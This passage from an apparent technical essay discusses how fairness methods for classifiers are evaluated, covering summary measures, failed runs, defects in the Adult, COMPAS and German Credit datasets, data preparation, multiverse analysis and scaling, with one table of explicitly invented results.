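A useless model can get a high score on this measure. If 70% of borrowers are good, approving everybody at every threshold gives p = 0.70 and f = 1, for a score of 0.824. A classifier with p = 0.75 and f = 0.90 scores lower, at 0.818. Averaging over settings also puts reweighting at a disadvantage, because reweighting is either on or off and Jones and colleagues counted half of its range as having no reweighting.

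A study can also report how many datasets fall under each of the four verdicts from the previous section. These counts are easy to understand, but most small datasets will be "undecided", so the share that are "better on both" understates how often a method improves both. A study that reports the counts should therefore also report the estimated changes.

### Counting failed runs

A method can fail because it runs out of memory, exceeds a time limit or doesn't converge. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether a method could have converged with more iterations. Different software versions of the same method can also fail at different rates, so a failure may be due to the software rather than the method.

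Leaving out failed runs favours a method that fails on difficult datasets. Some benchmarks instead give a failed run the score of random guessing. This works for accuracy but not for disparity, because random guessing treats the groups alike and would get a perfect disparity score.

When a fairness method fails, a better rule is to use the unconstrained model's results for both outcomes, since a bank in that position would probably fall back on its ordinary model. Under this rule, a method that reduces disparity by six points in each of three splits and fails in two has an average reduction of 3.6 points. The study should also report the number of failures and repeat the analysis using only the datasets on which every method ran. Nießl and colleagues found that the treatment of failures usually affected the rankings less than the choice of performance measure or datasets did.

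### A results table for many datasets

The following table compares two invented methods with an unconstrained model on 32 independent sources, using one scenario and 20 splits per source. Changes are in percentage points, and failed runs count as no change. An appendix should give the group sizes, measured changes and standard errors for every source.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 640 | 45 of 640, in 4 sources |
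| Mean change in accuracy (95% interval) | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.4) | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) |
| Mean change in disparity (95% interval) | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.5) | −4.0 (−6.3 to −1.7) |
| Median change in disparity | −3.8 | −3.5 |
| Sources where disparity fell / stayed the same / rose | 26 / 1 / 5 | 23 / 1 / 8 |
| Typical standard error within a source | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of true changes between sources | 3.0 | 6.0 |
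| 95% range for the true change on a new dataset | −10.1 to 2.1 | −16.0 to 8.0 |
| Chance that disparity rises by more than one point on a new dataset | 5% | 21% |
| Accuracy at a disparity of 0.05, compared with separate thresholds | −0.3 (−0.7 to 0.1) | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |
| Better on both / trade / worse on both / undecided | 1 / 9 / 0 / 22 | 1 / 9 / 2 / 20 |

X and Y have the same average effect on accuracy and disparity, but Y is riskier to use on a new dataset because it is about four times as likely as X to increase disparity by more than a point.

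## How the choice and preparation of datasets change the result

A method's average result over many datasets is useful only if those datasets resemble the ones people will use it on. Researchers chose the usual benchmark datasets because they were public and recorded a sensitive attribute, and later researchers reused them to make their results comparable. The datasets are therefore not a random sample of the records of banks, employers and courts.

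### How few datasets the papers use

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on fairness methods, of which 324 included experiments. The experiments covered 81 real datasets, but 59 of these appeared in only one or two publications. Six datasets appeared in at least a tenth of them:

| Dataset | Share of publications |
|---|---|
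| Adult | 77% |
| COMPAS | 51% |
| German Credit | 30% |
| Communities and Crime | 13% |
| Portuguese bank clients | 12% |
| Law School | 10% |

The publications used 2.7 datasets on average, and 90% used four or fewer. Only 143 of the 324 publications reported how many times they repeated the split, most often ten or five times. About 70% tested their method with only one type of classifier.

When 249 publications test their methods on the Adult dataset, much of their agreement may come from using the same 1994 survey. Researchers are also more likely to publish and build on methods that did well on Adult, which favours methods that happen to suit it. This is similar to choosing the fairest of many models on one test set.

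The datasets also cover few kinds of disadvantage. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 36 tabular datasets used in 142 publications. None recorded religion or political opinion. Three recorded a disability or health condition, but no experiment used it as the sensitive attribute.

### Defects in the three most popular datasets

The Adult dataset's income threshold of $50,000 is unusually high. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to a supplement of the Current Population Survey from 1994, when the median income was $26,000. Only 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for every woman would be right 89% of the time. A logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people, compared with 85% overall, although models often do worse on disadvantaged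 groups.

Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with exact incomes, moved the income threshold between about $6,000 and $70,000, and applied three fairness methods at each level: learning fair representations, the reductions method and separate decision thresholds for each group. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more at an income threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. Adult's $50,000 threshold therefore makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than a threshold near the median would. One likely reason is that a method has fewer decisions to change when few people in any group count as high earners.

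The high threshold also makes true positive rates less precise. If about a tenth of the 13,755 test records describe Black people, only about 165 of those records show high incomes. The 95% interval for this group's true positive rate would extend nearly eight percentage points either way, even though the whole dataset has almost 50,000 records.

ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the COMPAS dataset, made an error in selecting defendants. It collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so it had two years of follow-up only for people scored by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people scored after that date if they had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had one. This raised the dataset's two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

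The error hardly affects the false positive rate, false negative rate or accuracy of the original COMPAS risk scores, but correcting it raises the accuracy of predicting no new arrest for everybody from 55% to 64%. Models trained on COMPAS typically reach about 65%, so most of their apparent advantage over this constant prediction could disappear, although a model retrained on the corrected data might do better. A method that loses two percentage points of accuracy could then be worse than replacing predictions at random, as happened with the German Credit classifier.

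*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes measurement problems that correcting the dates would not fix. The records show arrests rather than offences, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The number of earlier arrests, a common feature in these models, has the same problem. Outcomes are also missing for people a court kept in jail, because they could not be arrested again. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the COMPAS data do not clearly show who was detained before trial, so researchers cannot easily correct for the missing outcomes.

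Such errors can make a trade-off appear where none exists or hide a real one. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police detect three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%, and demographic parity appears to reduce accuracy even for a perfect predictor. If the police instead detected a smaller share of offenders in the group that reoffends more, the records could show equal base rates when the true ones differed.

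German Credit's problem is the miscoded sex variable mentioned earlier. The corrected documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which follows a 2019 report by Grömping, shows that single men share a code with women who are or have been married. Most studies count all 310 people with this code as women. Simson and colleagues examined 22 publications that used German Credit, and ten of them nonetheless reported extracting sex from it.

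Mixing the groups usually shrinks the measured gap. If 60% of the people labeled women and 10% of those labeled men were women, and approval depended only on sex, the measured gap in approval rates would be half the true one. Marital status could also create a gap by itself, since it helps determine the code. A method that closes the measured gap may still leave women and men with different approval rates, and no one can check this from the data. Comparisons by age don't have this problem.

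### The same task in different states

Even an accurate dataset can be a poor guide to other places. To test this, Ding and colleagues created five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger US census survey. For the income task, they trained a gradient boosting model separately in each state and then applied the same three fairness methods, comparing white and Black people.

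Learning fair representations reduced the demographic parity difference by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A researcher who studied only one state could have found the accuracy loss negligible or substantial, depending on the state.

Part of this difference probably comes from the size of the smaller group. A method can close a gap of 18 points by changing 18% of that group's decisions. If the group makes up 2% of the population, this affects 0.36% of all decisions, so accuracy can't fall by more than 0.36 points. If the group makes up 30%, the limit is 5.4 points. Two datasets with the same disparity can therefore have very different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

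Ding and colleagues also compared training one national model with training one for each state. The table gives nationwide accuracy and the gap between the shares of white and Black people predicted to have a high income, both in percent.

| Method | National model | State models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 / 17.7 | 82.8 / 16.9 |
| Learning fair representations | 78.7 / 16.6 | 79.4 / 14.0 |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2 / 0.3 | 80.2 / −0.6 |

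Separate thresholds removed almost the entire gap and lowered accuracy by about two and a half points, in both the state models and the national one. Learning fair representations lowered accuracy by at least as much and left most of the gap. The state models with separate thresholds were a point more accurate than the national one, so the choice of where to apply a method also affected the result.

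Results did not carry over reliably between states. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could have a clear disparity in another. Results were more stable over time. When Ding and colleagues trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and disparity stayed about the same.

### How preparation changes the scores

Even two papers that name the same dataset may use different data. For *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) collected the accuracies that five papers reported. The accuracies differed by 17 percentage points for Adult and by nine for German Credit (0.69 to 0.78). Fairness methods often lower accuracy by only a point or two, so comparing a new method with an old paper's published accuracy is almost meaningless. Han and colleagues attribute the differences to data preparation and splits,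 although the papers also used different models.

They then prepared every dataset in a standard way and trained ordinary models on ten splits with different seeds. The table shows the demographic parity difference in percentage points, with its standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Records | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 1,000 | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
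| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| COMPAS, sex | 6,172 | 13.4 ± 2.5 |
| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| Census income, sex | 195,665 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| Census employment, sex | 378,817 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |

Han and colleagues advise against testing fairness methods on datasets, such as German Credit, where the disparity is very small or varies too much. Excluding them makes sense for ranking methods, but a benchmark that keeps only datasets with large, stable disparities can't show how often an ordinary model needs a fairness method.

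Papers often omit the details needed to reproduce their data. Simson, Fabris and Kern found that half of the experiments they checked did not clearly identify the features, and 16% gave too little information to identify the outcome. Only 39% had usable source code. Of 59 publications that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, 53 reduced it to two groups. Most of the 59 dropped defendants from other groups, some merged groups, and one kept all six categories.

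To measure the effect of such choices, the three researchers took nine papers that used the Portuguese bank data and found seven ways of preparing it. These involved two versions of the dataset, different sensitive attributes (age, job or marital status) and several ways of dividing people by age. The researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations, averaged the results over ten splits, and ranked the models.

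The rankings by F1 score were similar across the seven versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The rankings by equalized odds difference had an average correlation of only 0.04, so knowing the fairest model on one version was almost no help in predicting the fairest on another. Some of this instability is expected, because fairness by age and fairness by marital status are different properties. Sampling error can also reorder models whose disparities are close. Still, a paper that says only that it used "the bank dataset" leaves out information that can determine which model ranks first.

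A multiverse analysis lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports the whole range of results. For example, the earlier study of public health insurance by Simson and colleagues produced 61,440 models by combining the options for nine choices, including which features and racial groups to leave out of training, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use, and where to set the cutoff for a positive prediction.

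With the evaluation held fixed, the equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1, and accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. The next table shows how much of the variation in the equalized odds difference each choice explained.

| Choice | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which proportions to keep equal in the training and test sets | 37.5% |
| Combination of that choice with the cutoff | 31.3% |
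| Cutoff for a positive prediction | 8.1% |
| Any other choice or combination | Less than 1% each |

The effect of the cutoff depended on how the researchers had split the data, so they would have missed much of the variation if they had changed one choice at a time. The correlation between accuracy and disparity was only 0.19. The theoretical trade-off concerns the best attainable models, and most of the 61,440 models were probably far from the best, so the weak correlation doesn't contradict it.

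A multiverse analysis does not need to be this large. When the researchers analysed a random 1% of the combinations, or about 600 models, their estimates of how much each choice mattered had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results. A small sample was less reliable for ranking the choices that hardly mattered.

### From small datasets to large ones

More data makes estimates more precise but does not necessarily reduce disparity. Ding and colleagues compared their version of Adult with 1.6 million records from 2018. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 points in the smaller dataset and 14.8 in the larger one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because a far larger share of people earned more than $50,000 in 2018, and Ding and colleagues had shown that the income threshold affects disparity.

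Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, offer a theory of how the trade-off curve changes with scale. They had discrimination lawsuits in mind, where a claimant may have to show that a fairer model was possible but can't afford to train one as large as the defendant's. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. For a model with N parameters trained on D records, their formula has roughly the form

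lowest loss at disparity Δ = f(Δ) + constant + a/N^α + b/D^β.

The function f depends on the population but not on the size of the model or dataset. More data therefore lowers every point on the curve by the same amount. If reducing disparity from 0.20 to 0.05 adds 0.02 to the loss with 1,000 records, it also adds 0.02 with a million. A claimant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to their results and predict the curve for a large model.

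If this held for the datasets discussed here, small experiments could show how much performance a large model would lose when made fairer, even though the models in those experiments would perform worse overall. But the theory assumes that a model's excess error doesn't depend on the level of disparity and affects both groups' average predictions equally. Cen and colleagues consider this reasonable for large models, but it is doubtful for German Credit, where a model may estimate probabilities much less accurately for the smaller group. In the earlier three-tier example, this kind of error let a fairness method increase accuracy while reducing disparity, so the curve for a small dataset had a different shape.

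The experiments also leave this question open. Cen and colleagues generated artificial data with 10,000 records and 20 features, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The predicted curves matched the observed ones fairly well, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well, so predictions far beyond the tested sizes are less certain.

Another approach is to train a model on many artificial datasets and then apply it to a real one. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given some records with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new records without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into such a model, FairTFM.

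FairTFM learned to predict outcomes from artificial tables. In each table, a randomly chosen feature served as the sensitive attribute and was removed from the ordinary features. The training used a form of adversarial debiasing whose strength depends on a weight λ. The user must know the sensitive attribute for the example records, but not for the people whose outcomes the model predicts.

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks, formed by combining Ding's five prediction problems with three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. Compared with TabPFNv2.5, the strongest tabular foundation model in the study, FairTFM reduced disparity by 32% to 75% and lowered accuracy by 2% to 11%, depending on λ and the disparity measure. At λ = 0.7, it was on average more accurate and fairer than ordinary logistic regression.

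All 120 tasks come from the 2018 edition of one survey, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 unrelated datasets. The main results are also averages, which can hide states or attributes where the method did poorly. In Alabama, for example, conventional models trained with the reductions method had better trade-offs for age on both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

The researchers therefore added 12 tasks from six other widely used datasets. Again, the most accurate models had the largest disparities, and FairTFM reduced disparity but lost some accuracy. Of the FairTFM versions compared with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, the one with the lightest penalty had an area under the ROC curve of 0.803, the same as XGBoost without a fairness method. Adding the reductions method to XGBoost lowered its area under the curve to about 0.70 and left more disparity than that version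 of FairTFM. This comparison may make FairTFM look better than it is, because the reductions method aims at fair decisions rather than finely graded scores.

The main comparisons don't include TabPFNv2.5 with separate thresholds for each group, the kind of baseline that Cruz and Hardt recommend. Some of the best points on the published charts come from versions of FairTFM saved partway through training. A user would have to choose among these versions using validation records.

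### Keeping or retiring the small datasets

The best argument for including small datasets is that many real decisions rest on small samples. The fire department in the Ricci case had 118 candidates, and a small lender may have only a few hundred defaults to learn from. A method that works with a million census records may fail when it has to estimate group thresholds from 60 people, and testing only on large datasets would not reveal the problem.

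Researchers also want to compare new methods with old ones. Hort and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of Adult and COMPAS but still recommend using at least three datasets, including those two. Comparison with earlier work is a weaker reason to use them than it seems, because the published accuracies for Adult differ too much to compare directly. Researchers need to rerun the old methods for a fair comparison, and they can do that on any dataset.

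Ding and colleagues want to replace the Adult dataset because of its age, poor documentation and unusual income threshold. Bao and colleagues object to using COMPAS as a generic test because its arrest records are faulty, so a better score on them is little evidence that courts would treat people more fairly. Collecting more records in the same way would not solve either problem.

Small samples from large datasets could provide much of what the old benchmarks offer. A researcher could draw 1,000 records from a census task with over a million, train and adjust a model on them, and use the remaining records to measure the model's disparity almost exactly. Repeating this with new samples would show how often a method helps or harms at that sample size, and the samples would share very few people. But the samples would all come from one American survey, so researchers would still need data on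 credit, schools and health care from other sources.

Researchers can still include German Credit among those sources if they use the corrected version and compare borrowers by age instead of sex. It contains 1,000 loans from the 1970s, with bad loans overrepresented, so it is better suited to testing whether a method works with little data than to estimating what fairness would cost a bank today.
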